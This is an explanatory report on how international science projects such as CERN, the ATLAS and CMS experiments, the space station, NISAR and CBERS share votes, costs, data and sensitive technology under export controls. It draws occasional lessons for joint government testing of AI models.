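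CERN's member states owe 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to its *2026 annual contributions*. Germany pays 20.4 percent, about 121 times Estonia's share, but each has one vote in the Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, the budget needs two thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new member needs the agreement of every member. A state that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote unless the Council finds that the cause is beyond the state's control.

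Nine of CERN's 25 members can block a budget if everyone votes, and the nine that pay least together contribute 5.8 percent of the money. The large contributors have reduced this risk in the Finance Committee, which examines the budget before the Council votes. Under the committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022), each state has one vote there too, but a recommendation on the budget also needs the support of states that pay 70 percent of the contributions of those present. Abstentions count as votes against. If every member attends, Germany and any one of Britain, France and Italy can together stop a recommendation, since each of these pairs pays more than 30 percent. According to an earlier CERN draft resolution on this double majority, financial decisions should have satisfactory support "in terms of budgetary contributions".

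Members also watch how much of their money comes back to their companies. CERN classes a member as poorly balanced if its share of supply contracts is smaller than its share of the budget. CERN's current list, *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, puts Germany and Britain, the two largest payers, in that group, but not France or Italy. A poorly balanced member can qualify for tenders that CERN opens to fewer countries.

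The CERN convention requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available, and it sets no utilisation shares. Partners on the space station have to ration crew time because an hour given to one experiment is lost to another, but a particle measurement remains available however many countries use it.

### What India and Pakistan pay for

Since 2010, states have been able to join CERN as associate members. An associate pays at least 10 percent of what it would owe as a full member, with a minimum of about a million Swiss francs a year. For 2026, India pays 18.9 million francs and Pakistan 2.0 million. If India pays exactly 10 percent, its full dues would be about 189 million, slightly more than Britain's.

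Latvia's treaty with CERN, the *Agreement Between the Republic of Latvia and the European Organization*, follows the standard terms for associates. Latvia may take part in the scientific and training programmes. Its delegates may attend and speak at all but the closed Council meetings, but they cannot vote. Its citizens may hold temporary jobs at CERN, and its companies may bid for contracts. Their combined value should not exceed Latvia's annual payment, and if it comes close, CERN may stop considering new Latvian bids and applicants. At best, then, an associate recovers its payment through wages and contracts, and gains the science and training as well.

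Pakistan has reached its contract ceiling for 2026 and India has not. Contracts were a large part of the attraction for India, which had helped build the Large Hadron Collider and two of its detectors. India signed in 2016, agreeing to pay 11.5 million francs a year. Arun Srivastava of India's Atomic Energy Commission told The Hindu at the time that the "most significant outcome" was that Indian industry could bid to develop sophisticated equipment. He added that the Council made most of its decisions by consensus anyway.

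India contributes more to CERN than 11 of its 25 full members do, but it has no vote because it pays the discounted rate of an associate member. It could ask to become a full member, but it would then owe ten times as much for one vote out of 26.

A small country can find that route hard for a different reason. A state on the way to full membership starts by paying 25 percent of its full dues (Tsesmelis, 2017, *CERN's Enlargement Policy*) and has to show that it has a solid base in particle physics. Cyprus started on that path in 2016. A visiting team found that its physics community still needed to grow and needed more funding, and Cyprus asked to become an ordinary associate instead. CERN's Council agreed in its *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025).

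### How the United States bought into the collider

The United States paid a fixed amount to take part in one CERN project, but it is neither a member nor an associate member. If it joined as a member, it would pay more than any other under the income formula, unless the Council set a ceiling, and would still have a single vote.

In March 1997, Joe Barton, a Texas congressman, opposed a plan to give CERN about 530 million dollars for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), according to *Revised LHC deal quiets congress*. Many members of Congress resented what they saw as Europe's failure to support the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger American machine that Congress had cancelled while it was under construction in Texas. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, led the effort to change the draft agreement. The negotiators then added a guarantee that American scientists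 would have a role in research at the LHC.

The United States and CERN signed their agreement on 8 December 1997. The United States promised 531 million dollars in goods and services, the American Institute of Physics reported at the time. Parts for the two large detectors, ATLAS and CMS, accounted for 331 million. American national laboratories received 110 million to design and make equipment for the places where the beams collide, and another 90 million went to purchases from American companies. The American contribution could not exceed 531 million, and CERN was responsible for any cost overruns.

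The Council made the United States an observer at the same session, which gave it a seat but no vote. Congress could tell voters that the price was fixed and that American laboratories and firms would do the work. CERN got equipment that it would have struggled to pay for from its own budget, but it also took on the financial risk of the whole machine, much as NASA covered its own overruns on NISAR. Other non-members made similar but smaller commitments. Canada agreed to provide equipment worth 30 million Canadian dollars, and Russia, whose cooperation with CERN has since ended, agreed to contribute to both the accelerator and the detectors.

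### Inside ATLAS and CMS

CERN pays only part of the cost of the experiments, and the rest comes from funding agencies in both member and non-member states, as CERN's *Our Member States* explains. The physicists organise themselves into collaborations of universities and laboratories, which have their own rules about money and votes.

Each funding agency signs a memorandum of understanding with CERN that lists the parts its institutes will deliver, such as particle sensors or the electronics that read them out, and gives each part a value in Swiss francs. The memorandum is not legally binding, but an agency that defaults angers its colleagues, who have to fill the gap.

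The listed value covers materials and industrial contracts but leaves out the salaries of the institutes' own staff. This helps partners from poorer countries, because their low wages don't reduce the recorded value of their contribution, as India's did on NISAR. An institute in India and one in Switzerland get the same credit for the same part. If an institute spends more than the listed value, it usually has to cover the difference itself.

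A common fund pays for shared equipment, including the large magnets and the cavern's cooling and power systems. Agencies contribute cash or do some of the shared work themselves. After construction, each agency's payment towards the common running costs depends on how many of its scientists with doctorates sign the collaboration's papers, so a country that sends more people to use the detector pays more.

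Each collaboration has a board on which every institute has a representative and, as a rule, one vote. The board sets policy and elects the scientific leader, called the spokesperson. A separate body of funding agencies and CERN management oversees the finances. American universities have many votes in ATLAS and CMS even though the United States has none in CERN's Council. A country whose physicists are spread over five universities has five votes, but it would have only one if they all worked at the same institute.

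Anyone who proposes a "CERN for AI" has to choose between the model of CERN's collaborations, which suits partners that bring parts and skills, and that of its Council, which suits governments willing to pay a yearly bill.

### A partner with 2 percent and one essential part

A state that can pay 2 percent of the cost of a joint mission might make a part that the mission cannot work without. That part is on the critical path, meaning that a delay in making it delays the whole mission.

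| | Space station | CERN Council | ATLAS or CMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | its part, plus about 2 percent of common running costs | about 25 million Swiss francs a year in cash | its part, plus payments to the common fund |
| Vote | a seat, with NASA deciding most deadlocks | one vote, the same as Germany | one vote for each of its institutes |
| Use | about 2 percent of laboratory space, power and crew time | the whole scientific programme | the collaboration's data |
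| Effect of the essential part | it can refuse changes to the part while an appeal is open | none | no formal effect |

Canada is the closest real case on the station. The 1998 agreement calls its contribution, a robotic system for assembling and servicing the station, "an essential part", but this did not increase Canada's share. A partner's share depends more on the kind of part it supplies than on how badly the others need that part. If the imagined state built a small laboratory instead, and the partners treated it as they treated Japan and Europe, the state would keep 51 percent of the space inside the laboratory but still have only about 2 percent of the astronauts' time.

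Austria and Denmark each pay about 2 percent of CERN's budget. Each has one of the 25 votes in the Council, or 4 percent, but only about 2 percent of the weight when the Finance Committee counts contributions. Supplying an essential part would not give them more weight in either body, because the Council deals in cash contributions. A state would have to bring the part to an experiment, where its physicists would work with the same data as everyone else's. If it had three of the 200 institutes in a collaboration, it would have 1.5 percent of the votes there.

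The station therefore gives a small partner a return in proportion to its contribution, while CERN gives it a more than proportional share of both influence and science. A state that wants a result it can share, such as a measurement, should prefer CERN's terms. A state that wants guaranteed time on a machine that others also want to use is safer with a fixed share, even a small one.

### Whether small partners are decorative

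A critic could conclude from these rules that small partners are there mainly so that the largest partner can call its project international. NASA decides when the station partners can't agree, and nobody can add a module without American consent. Four states pay 58 percent of CERN's budget, and two of them can stop a budget recommendation. India pays for a seat that lets it speak but not vote. On this view, supplying an essential part leaves a small partner worse off, because it has committed its money and its best engineers to a machine whose future others will decide.

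This has a good deal of truth for votes, but much less for use. No majority can take away Canada's 2.3 percent share. ESA keeps control of its own laboratory, and a chair's ruling cannot force a change to it while an appeal is under way. Ferrazzani and Farand (2014) called the station's legal experience a useful model for later cooperation. Both worked for ESA, so they were not neutral, but ESA is a junior partner.

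Supplying an essential part also gives a small partner power that does not appear in the voting rules. Brazil had this power when it won concessions from China on CBERS while in default. It is hard to use often, because a partner that withholds its part also stops its own scientists' work, loses what it has already spent and gives the others a reason to find a second supplier next time.

The leverage a partner gains by supplying equipment lasts longer in some projects than in others. Once an institute has delivered a set of sensors and its colleagues have sealed them inside a detector, the other partners need the institute much less. On the International Space Station, each partner has to keep its own hardware working for as long as the station flies, which requires spares, engineers and trained controllers on the ground. The other partners still need Canada every time the robotic arm has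 to move something.

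## Who sees the data

India has no vote in CERN's Council, but Indian physicists who work on the CMS detector see the same collision data as their German and American colleagues. A scientist can usually do more with that access than with a vote. A joint project produces four kinds of information, and the value of access depends on which of them the partners share.

Raw data are the signals that an instrument records. Specialists turn them into calibrated data by correcting the instrument's known errors and converting the signals into physical quantities, such as the strength of the radar echo from a field. Analysis methods are the software and rules that scientists use to draw conclusions from calibrated data. Published results are those conclusions, with as much explanation as fits in a paper.

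A partner that receives only the results has to take them on trust. If it also has the calibrated data, it can repeat the analysis and do its own, though it still relies on whoever did the calibration. With the raw data it can redo the calibration too, provided it has the software and people who know the instrument well. In a joint test of an AI model, the model's answers would be the raw data, the scores would be the calibrated data, the questions and scoring rules would be the information needed for calibration, and the report would contain the results.

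### NISAR's two channels

According to JPL, NISAR sends its data to the ground by two routes. NASA's ground stations receive all the data from the American L-band radar. JPL processes them, and the Alaska Satellite Facility, NASA's archive for radar images, distributes them. ISRO's stations in India and Antarctica receive all the data from the Indian S-band radar and some of the L-band data. India's National Remote Sensing Centre (NRSC), part of ISRO, processes these and distributes them through a portal called Bhoonidhi.

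NASA released its L-band data in stages, according to Alaska Satellite Facility's *Available NISAR Data*. It published 25 samples on 23 January 2026 and more than 100,000 files on 27 February. The February files were not yet fully calibrated and were meant mainly to let users learn to handle the format. On 20 July, NASA released calibrated data for everything the radar had observed since 17 June, along with the first raw signals. On 6 November, it added a fully checked version for observations from 21 October onwards. For the months before that, users still have the July version, which NASA plans to replace when it reprocesses the older data.

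ISRO released a few S-band samples from the NISAR satellite in June. Regular distribution started with the satellite's 25th observation cycle, which began on 8 July, according to ISRO's *NISAR S-Band SAR Data Products Release* (2026).

| | American L-band data | Indian S-band data |
|---|---|---|
| Public archive | Alaska Satellite Facility | Bhoonidhi |
| What users can download | everything from raw signals to soil moisture maps | calibrated images and products made from them, but no raw signals |
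| Area | nearly all land and ice | India and selected sites elsewhere |
| Usual delay | 2 to 10 hours for raw signals, 36 to 72 hours for the rest | about 48 hours |
| Older data | reprocessing planned for 2027 | reprocessing in stages, with no published date |

Neither archive is complete as of December 2026. In July, NASA promised the full L-band record by the end of the year (*NISAR L-Band Data Released, Expanding Record of Surface Changes*, 2026), but the reprocessing has since been delayed to 2027. The public still has no L-band images from late January to mid-June 2026, except of a few areas the science team chose.

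Both agencies describe their data as open, and both let anyone download them free of charge after registering. Under the Indian Space Policy of 2023, satellite data with a resolution of 5 metres or coarser are free for everyone. Finer data are free only for Indian government bodies, which have to sign a declaration first, and everyone else pays, according to NRSC's *Bhoonidhi* (2025). *ISRO's Updates on SAR CEOS-ARD products* (Jayasri, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) gives NISAR's resolution as 3 to 10 metres, depending on how the radar is operating. Some NISAR data are therefore finer than the 5-metre threshold, but ISRO has put NISAR in the open category anyway.

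The S-band data have narrower coverage mostly because ISRO collects them only over the places it wants to study, rather than because of secrecy. That doesn't explain why the release omits the raw S-band signals, for which ISRO has defined a format. An Indian scientist who doubts the American calibration can download the raw signals and redo it with JPL's open-source processing software, but an American outside the project cannot check the Indian calibration this way.

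The two agencies agreed on common file formats, so a scientist can lay an image from one radar over an image from the other. The shared formats are also an interface between the agencies, and they let each agency keep its own release rules.

### How CBERS images became free

Brazil and China originally meant to sell the images from their CBERS satellites but found few buyers. INPE sold fewer than 1,000 CBERS images a year, about half as many as it sold from Landsat, the American equivalent, according to *From Security Asset to Shared Infrastructure* (Oliveira and Mekonen, 2026).

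In June 2004, Brazil and China signed a data policy that kept price lists and revenue sharing for sales abroad but let each country decide on its own how to distribute the images its ground stations received. Under that clause, INPE announced on 28 June that Brazilians could download every CBERS-2 image received in Brazil free of charge. A 1997 Brazilian decree required the defence ministry's permission to distribute satellite images of Brazilian territory, and INPE went ahead without waiting for the law to change.

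INPE distributed 53,000 images in the first eight months and more than 350,000 by January 2008, which is over 90 times the old rate of sales. By the end of September 2009 it had given away a million satellite images. NASA counted 716,889 of them as CBERS images, and the rest were from Landsat.

People download free images more casually than they buy them, so these numbers overstate the growth in real use. But other evidence suggests that new people started using them. GIM International's *Joint China-Brazil Remote Sensing Satellites* reports that more than 6,000 users from over 2,500 institutions accessed the images within about six months. According to EOmag, more than half of the registered users who replied to an INPE survey had never worked with satellite images before. By the end of 2011, private companies made up 51 percent of users, educational institutions 26 percent and government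 23 percent, according to Epiphanio and Silva (2012), who both worked at INPE.

The United States made its Landsat archive free in 2008, and within two years the number of images it distributed annually rose from 25,000 to 2.5 million. Since distribution rose similarly in a rich country with a different satellite, price was probably the main obstacle in Brazil too.

Oliveira and Mekonen also describe how the images let Brazilian environmental groups and prosecutors check the government's deforestation figures, which made it harder for officials or landowners to deny that forest was disappearing. A partner that opens its data also gives its own citizens a way to check its claims, and some governments will see that as a drawback.

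### Equal access inside the collider experiments

ATLAS and CMS handle their data in nearly the opposite way to NASA. Everyone inside the collaboration sees everything, and outsiders wait for years.

Every member can work with the full dataset. An institute that built one layer of a detector does not own the signals from that layer, which would be of little use alone because physicists need all the layers to reconstruct a collision. Members also share a network of about 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries, where the experiments store and process their data. A member can send an analysis to the centres that hold the data, so a physicist in Islamabad does not need a large data centre at home to run the same analysis as someone in Geneva.

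In return, members give up the right to publish on their own. Nobody may present a result from the shared data until the collaboration has reviewed and approved it. Each paper lists every qualified member as an author, usually in alphabetical order. Newcomers qualify by spending a good part of a year on shared work, such as calibrating sensors or checking data quality. ATLAS and CMS each listed nearly 3,000 authors on their Higgs discovery papers, and their joint 2015 paper on the particle's mass had 5,154.

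Collective authorship credits people whose work makes the results possible but rarely leads to a paper of its own. It also puts a small university's name on a major discovery. But people outside the collaboration can't tell from the paper who had the main idea. This especially hurts young physicists from little-known institutes, who need to prove what they did when they apply for jobs.

CERN adopted a common open data policy for its experiments in 2020. Papers are free to read immediately. The experiments start releasing calibrated data about five years after collecting them, and aim to release all of them by the time the collaboration closes. They do not release the full raw data, on the grounds that outsiders could not make sensible use of them. CMS had already begun releasing data in 2014. ATLAS made its first large release for researchers in July 2024, covering more than 7 billion collisions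 from 2015 and 2016.

The delay in releasing data rewards the people who built the detector. Some of them spent 15 years on it before the first collision, and might not have done so if rivals could publish from the data on the first day. The delay also protects slower teams within the collaboration, often from poorer countries. NASA has less need for this reward because it pays its engineers to build a satellite for other people to use.

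### Fixing the method before looking

Physicists can also mislead themselves with data they are entitled to see. Suppose a team looking for a new particle has to decide which collisions to keep and which to discard as noise. If its members can see how each choice changes the result, they may unintentionally favor the choices that make an interesting bump grow.

A blind analysis prevents this by fixing the method first. The team hides the part of the data where the signal should appear and tunes its selection rules on simulated collisions and real data from outside that part. It looks at the hidden data only after freezing the rules, which physicists call unblinding. CMS analysed its 2012 data for the Higgs search in this way.

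Blinding does not help if the frozen method contains an error. A team that discovers the error after unblinding has to correct it knowing which way the correction will shift the result.

### Two detectors find the same particle

Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964. It falls apart almost instantly, so physicists can only look for what it leaves behind. The clearest traces are pairs of photons (particles of light) and groups of four electrons or muons (heavier relatives of the electron). Physicists use the energies and directions of these particles to calculate the mass of whatever produced them. Ordinary collisions give masses spread smoothly over a wide range, while a new particle adds a bump at one value.

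Particle physicists measure how surprising a bump in their data is in standard deviations, or sigma. By convention, a discovery needs five sigma, which means that ordinary collisions alone would produce a bump at least that large about once in 3.5 million tries.

In December 2011, ATLAS reported a bump of 3.6 sigma near a mass of 126 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and CMS reported one of 2.6 sigma near 124 GeV. Neither was strong enough to claim a discovery. The accelerator then ran at higher energy, and by June 2012 each experiment had roughly doubled its data. At a seminar on 4 July, ATLAS announced 5.0 sigma and CMS 4.9. The table shows the figures from the papers the two collaborations submitted at the end of July.

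| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| How it measures photons | layers of lead and liquid argon | lead tungstate crystals |
| Photon pairs | 4.5 sigma | 4.1 sigma |
| Four electrons or muons | 3.6 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| All types of decay together | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |
| Expected if the theory was right | 4.9 sigma | 5.8 sigma |
| Mass | 126.0 GeV | 125.3 GeV |

ATLAS did better than expected and CMS did worse, so the gap between 5.9 and 5.0 sigma is weak evidence of which detector was better. Neither figure accounts for the teams having searched a range of masses, which made a chance bump somewhere more likely. When CMS allowed for this, its figure fell to about 4.6 sigma, while ATLAS stayed just above five. A strict reader could have rejected the CMS result if it had been the only one.

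The two masses differed by only 0.7 GeV, and each had an uncertainty of about 0.6 GeV. Two bumps would be unlikely to appear so close together by chance. The agreement also ruled out most kinds of mistake, which a high sigma cannot do because it only measures how unlikely a bump that large would be by chance.

In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported, at six sigma, that neutrinos from CERN had travelled faster than light. The team later found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in its timing system. ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory, measured neutrinos from CERN and found that they travelled at the speed of light. An error in one detector's cables or software would not have affected the other.

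ATLAS and CMS had different magnets, sensors, software and people, and each kept its unreleased results from the other. But they used the same accelerator, many of the same theoretical calculations and a common statistical method they had agreed on in 2011. A mistake in any of these could have misled both.

Two detectors can also show the same false signal by chance. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported an excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV, at about 3.6 and 2.6 sigma. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the possible new particle. By August 2016 the experiments had collected about four times as much new data, and the excess had disappeared. The 2011 hints of the Higgs boson had been about as strong, so agreement between the two teams was convincing only once each team's own evidence was strong.

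Few joint missions can afford independent replication, since the parts for each detector cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs. NISAR has two radars, but they use different wavelengths to measure partly different things, so they do not replicate each other. Where there is only one instrument, the partners can still have two teams analyse the same raw data separately, which catches mistakes in the analysis but not in the instrument.

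### When skill is unequal

Open data favour people who already know how to use them. The first outside group to publish a physics study from CMS's open data, in 2017, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which already had ample access to particle physics.

NISAR poses the same difficulty. The main type of map-aligned S-band image averages 54 gigabytes per file, and the L-band version averages 61, according to ISRO's *Bhoonidhi* (2026). At 10 megabits per second, one S-band file would take 12 hours to download. OSGeo's *Open Source Access Options for NASA-ISRO Synthetic Aperture Radar (NISAR) Mission Data* notes that the file format is also unfamiliar to many users. NASA trained more than 240 early users from at least 40 countries, which shows interest but not yet results.

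Even so, the best evidence suggests that free data narrow the gap. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied about 24,000 publications that used Landsat images. When the images became cheaper and easier to share, the number and quality of publications rose, and scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately. Newcomers tended to study neglected regions near home. The study covers only people who published, so it does not measure how many others tried and gave up.

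Before Brazil made CBERS images free, INPE had been training specialists since the 1970s and had released its own free mapping software in the late 1990s. African countries had a harder start. In 2007 Brazil and China agreed to let ground stations in South Africa, Spain and Italy pass on CBERS images free across Africa, according to the South African Government's *Science and Technology on Brazil and China distributing satellite*, and in 2010 they extended free access to all developing countries. But a country still needed a receiving system to get the images directly from the satellite, according to Brazzil's *Brazilian Satellite Images Are Offered Free to the World*. South Africa has one and now receives images with a resolution of 2 metres. It is much less clear how many people elsewhere on the continent use the images.

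Shared computing would help poorer users more than another free download, because they could analyse the files without downloading them. The collider experiments provide it to all their members. ISRO has built a similar online workspace for NISAR, where users can run their own programs where the data is stored, but in July 2026 it was open only to selected members of ISRO's science team.

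## How sensitive technology is protected

A space agency can give away everything a radar records and still keep secret how it built the radar. The techniques that make a sensor or a rocket work well often serve weapons too, and a company that has spent years perfecting a part does not want competitors to copy it. States that build things together have four ways of protecting such knowledge:

- They can license the transfer. The government of the country that holds the technology decides, item by item, what a foreign partner may receive and what it may do with it.
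- They can deliver a black box. A partner hands over a working part, documents its interface and withholds its inner design.
- They can leave sensitive work out by charter. The founding agreement limits the project to subjects that need no secrecy.
- They can forbid the partnership. A state bars its own agencies from working with a particular country.

Most missions combine several of these. On NISAR, American export law applied even though each agency kept the inside of its radar to itself.

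### Two American rulebooks

Export controls are national laws that require a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technical data to foreigners. The United States has two main sets. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover listed defence items, including launch vehicles and some spacecraft. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items with both commercial and military uses, such as satellite navigation equipment. The EAR are easier to comply with because they have broader exceptions that allow exports without a licence.

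According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA defines an export as the "transfer of anything to a foreign person or foreign destination". Under this definition, an American engineer who explains a controlled drawing to a Japanese colleague in California has exported it.

At the start of a joint project, NASA managers are supposed to draw up a plan for what they will share with the partner. NASA requires this plan when the partner is from a country that is neither in NATO nor a major non-NATO ally, such as India. The managers then apply for licences, each of which can take six months. NASA's contractors also need an agreement with each foreign partner before they discuss technical matters with it. The State Department must approve each agreement, which can also take six months. The Global Precipitation Measurement satellites needed 20 to 30 agreements, and the James Webb Space Telescope,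 which NASA built with Europe and Canada, needed more than 200.

The government began to loosen the rules in October 2013 with categories such as aircraft, and in late 2014 it moved many civil and scientific satellites from the ITAR list to the EAR. By October 2014, the State Department was handling 64 percent fewer licences in the categories it had revised. An export official at one NASA centre estimated that the new rules would have made most of the Webb telescope's 200 agreements unnecessary. The telescope itself stayed on the ITAR list because some of the technology in its main mirror could have military uses. In October 2024, the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for some spacecraft and parts going to Australia, Canada and Britain.

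### Marked drawings on the space station

The space station partners have their own rules in addition to national law. Under their 1998 agreement, each partner must share the technical data and goods that both sides of a transfer consider necessary, unless its own laws forbid it. Data for fitting parts together and for safety normally move without restriction. If the receiver needs detailed design or manufacturing data for these purposes, the sender may mark them with a notice. The receiving agency and its contractors may use marked data only for their work on the station and need the sender's written permission to pass them to anyone else. A partner that leaves the station must still respect the notices.

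Under this arrangement, the sender has to decide what is sensitive and say so in writing. The arrangement also relies on good faith, since the agreement provides no inspectors to check what a contractor in Moscow or Houston does with a marked drawing.

The American dual-use list also puts certain station items in their own category, which makes them quicker to share. Artemis, the American programme to return astronauts to the Moon with European, Japanese and Canadian hardware, had no such category at the time of the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Partnerships with International Space Agencies for the Artemis Campaign* (2023), and regulators had not classified its parts consistently. The agreements also didn't let NASA employ partner countries' astronauts, or share information with them, before or after a mission. The auditors recommended a full-time export control team for Artemis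 and a special category for its planned lunar space station, and NASA agreed to both.

### When engineers may not talk

Thirteen foreign space agencies told the Inspector General in the 2016 audit that American export controls made cooperation harder, and one called ITAR "the largest inhibitor of technical exchange". Foreign agencies have an interest in looser rules, but six of the seven NASA project managers in the audit also thought the rules harmed their projects. On the Webb telescope and two other missions, foreign teams ran into hardware problems, and the rules kept NASA engineers from sharing the solutions they knew. Some managers had to ask their partners to leave the room during meetings.

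The most expensive case was Astro-E2, an X-ray satellite that NASA and the Japanese space agency launched in July 2005. About three weeks later, a fault in the liquid helium cooling system disabled its main instrument. According to NASA's accident report, one contributing factor was a failure to carry out a plan for sharing technical data, mainly because people had misunderstood what ITAR allowed. The project's managers knew that export law might get in the way, but they did not work out an information-sharing plan with NASA's export officials early on. When they needed permission, it was too late to get it. Better planning under the same rules might have saved the instrument.

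Fear of penalties makes misunderstandings of export rules more likely, because people can be prosecuted for sharing too much but usually face no penalty for sharing too little. In 2008, three large American contractors paid 22 million dollars to settle export cases unrelated to NASA. On SOFIA, an airborne telescope, a German official gave NASA staff a technical document, and they went through the long process of getting a licence to return it, though they did not need one.

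### Waiting for permission to sign

NASA needs the State Department's approval before it can negotiate most agreements with a foreign agency. State officials are supposed to complete this first review in 20 days. Of the 84 packages NASA submitted between 2012 and 2014, State had approved 82 by the time of the audit, only four of them within the deadline. The average wait was 87 days for packages from 2012, 132 for those from 2013 and 100 for those from 2014. A proposed agreement with Spain had been waiting for 681 days. Ten of the 15 foreign agencies in the survey said processing time complicated their work with NASA.

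Little of this delay was due to secrecy. The State Department had one legal officer to review NASA's agreements, and it treated even minor NASA agreements under international law as significant. Extensions and substantive changes needed a new review. NASA added to the delay by carrying paper files by hand through at least seven of its offices.

The delays have rarely stopped a mission. When NASA joined Hayabusa 2, a Japanese mission to collect pieces of an asteroid, the first approval took 148 days, and the partners signed their agreement about two weeks before the launch in 2014. They had kept working under an interim agreement, and Japanese officials said the delay caused no significant problems. The 2023 audit found that NASA's robotic missions with foreign partners had smaller cost overruns on average than its purely American ones, despite being more complex. But the paperwork can discourage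 smaller projects, and one large foreign agency told the auditors that it tried to do those with agencies other than NASA.

In 2014, the State Department promised a two-week review for projects under a standing framework agreement, which settles the general legal terms with a partner in advance. Two early reviews, for projects with Norway and Germany, took 50 and 105 days. In 2023, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that processing times remained long and still recommended that NASA route the files automatically.

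Governments that want to test AI models together could avoid much of this delay by agreeing on the framework before there is a model to test. A company may release a new model within months of the last one, so after a 100-day wait the governments could be testing an outdated model.

### What a black box has to reveal

A partner that delivers a finished part has fewer technical drawings to license. According to the 2016 audit, NASA deliberately took this approach when Russia joined the space station because it worried about protecting its technology. The station's modules were separate, like NISAR's radars, so the partners exchanged only the technical information needed to join them.

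Besides the interface, the receiver has to know how the box can fail, including whether it might leak, overheat or drain the battery. The owner has to describe these dangers without revealing the design that causes them. On Astro-E2, the auditors thought that too little information about the instrument's components had made them harder to fit into the satellite.

Accidents put the most pressure on this boundary. In February 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite from the American company Space Systems/Loral, crashed seconds after launch. Loral's engineers took part in a review of the Chinese investigation and passed on their comments without a licence. A congressional committee later concluded that their advice could help China make its missiles more reliable. The engineers' skill at finding out why a complicated machine had failed was a bigger concern than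 the satellite's design, and such skill is hard to protect with physical barriers. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites and their parts under ITAR from 1999, the strict regime that the later reform loosened.

A company that lets outsiders query its AI model over the internet but keeps the weights private is also delivering a black box. Testers can record what the model does, but the explanation for any dangerous behavior may lie in the weights or the training.

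### CERN's open charter

Under its 1953 convention, CERN does only purely scientific and fundamental research and "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", so it needs fewer licences and physical safeguards. It must publish its results, so a government that wanted to use the laboratory for weapons research would have to reveal its findings, and a spy gains little by stealing what will soon appear in a journal. American export rules also generally exempt published research, so physicists can discuss their analyses freely.

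The charter allowed countries to join that could not have worked together on a military project. CERN's twelve founding states included NATO countries, neutral Sweden and Switzerland, and communist Yugoslavia. In 1967, during the Cold War, CERN agreed with the Soviet Union to run experiments at a large new accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow.

A charter governs the purpose of the work, but some of the equipment is still sensitive. For example, the detectors need electronics that can survive intense radiation, as do military satellites. A supplier may therefore need a licence even for a component used only to measure particles.

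The method also works only for subjects far from any weapon. Rocket research would not qualify, because no charter could make a rocket harmless. Tests of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon could not meet CERN's terms either, since they concern a weapon and the testers have good reason to keep the questions secret. Research on how to measure a model's honesty would fit much better.

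### The law against working with China

The American restriction on NASA's work with China is usually called the Wolf Amendment, after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman from Virginia. He chaired the subcommittee that handled NASA's budget and put the clause into its funding law (The Aerospace Corporation, 2025). The ban on bilateral work applies to both NASA and the White House science office, and covers Chinese-owned companies as well as the Chinese government, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. Neither body may pay to host official Chinese visitors at NASA sites. To get an exception, NASA must first certify to Congress that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology to China.

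NASA has used the exception sparingly. By 2015, the United States and China had exchanged data on Himalayan glaciers, the Moon, the Earth's shape, and air traffic management. Most of the data NASA provided was already public. In early 2021, NASA and China's space agency exchanged orbital data for their Mars spacecraft to avoid collisions. In 2023, NASA certified that scientists it funds could apply to borrow Moon samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission.

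The law covers only bilateral work, so Americans and Chinese can still meet in larger groups, but officials have sometimes applied it more widely. In 2013, a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese astronomers who wanted to attend a conference on planets around other stars. Several American scientists announced a boycott, Wolf himself wrote that the law did not apply to such meetings, and NASA reversed the decision.

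The restriction has tightened since then. In September 2025, NASA barred Chinese citizens with US visas from its buildings and computer networks. Payload reports that the leaders of the space committees in both houses support the law. A NASA bill that came before Congress in early 2026 would restrict federal funds for certain activities involving China's space programme (U.S. Congress, 2026).

At a debate hosted by The Aerospace Corporation and George Washington University, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute argued for keeping the amendment because China's military is closely tied to its civil space programme, including work at leading universities. He thought comparisons with Apollo-Soyuz were irrelevant because the Soviet Union had valued transparency more than China does. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council argued for repeal. In his view, ITAR and similar rules already protect the technology,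 while the amendment makes even a small joint project depend on a major change of policy.

Hart is right that the amendment overlaps with the export rules, which would bar listed American components from going to China even without it. The amendment also limits contact itself. That limit would matter most if China learned mainly by meeting people or getting into their computers, and NASA's counterintelligence staff did tell the Inspector General in 2016 that China was one of the country's top cyber threats. But the amendment treats a glacier survey the same as a rocket engine, though only the engine is worth keeping secret.

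### Building SVOM without American parts

European agencies may work with China, but American export law can still restrict what they send there. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to a listed part wherever it goes, so a French instrument containing even one listed American component needs US government approval to go to China.

The French space agency, CNES, faced the problem of protecting sensitive technology on SVOM, a satellite that looks for gamma-ray bursts, which are brief and extremely bright explosions in distant galaxies. CNES signed an agreement with the Chinese space agency in 2006 and a revised one in 2014. China took charge of the satellite, the launch and the operations, and each country was responsible for two of the four instruments.

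French engineers replaced every American component for which they could find a reasonable substitute, SpaceNews reported in the mid-2010s. This was difficult because the list of restricted parts kept changing. Fabienne Casoli, then the agency's deputy director for science, said some parts were added after her team had chosen them. For the few American parts that remained, the team had to guess whether Washington would restrict them before the launch. She said the American rules had also prolonged the talks with China over who would build what.

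The finished satellite has a clear boundary between the two countries' equipment. A French telescope called ECLAIRs scans the sky for bursts and calculates their positions. It sends each position to an onboard processing unit, which checks that the Sun and Moon are out of the way. The Chinese satellite body then makes its own checks, including whether it has enough power, and turns towards the burst within two to three minutes. ECLAIRs only has to supply a direction, so its builders need no details of how the satellite steers.

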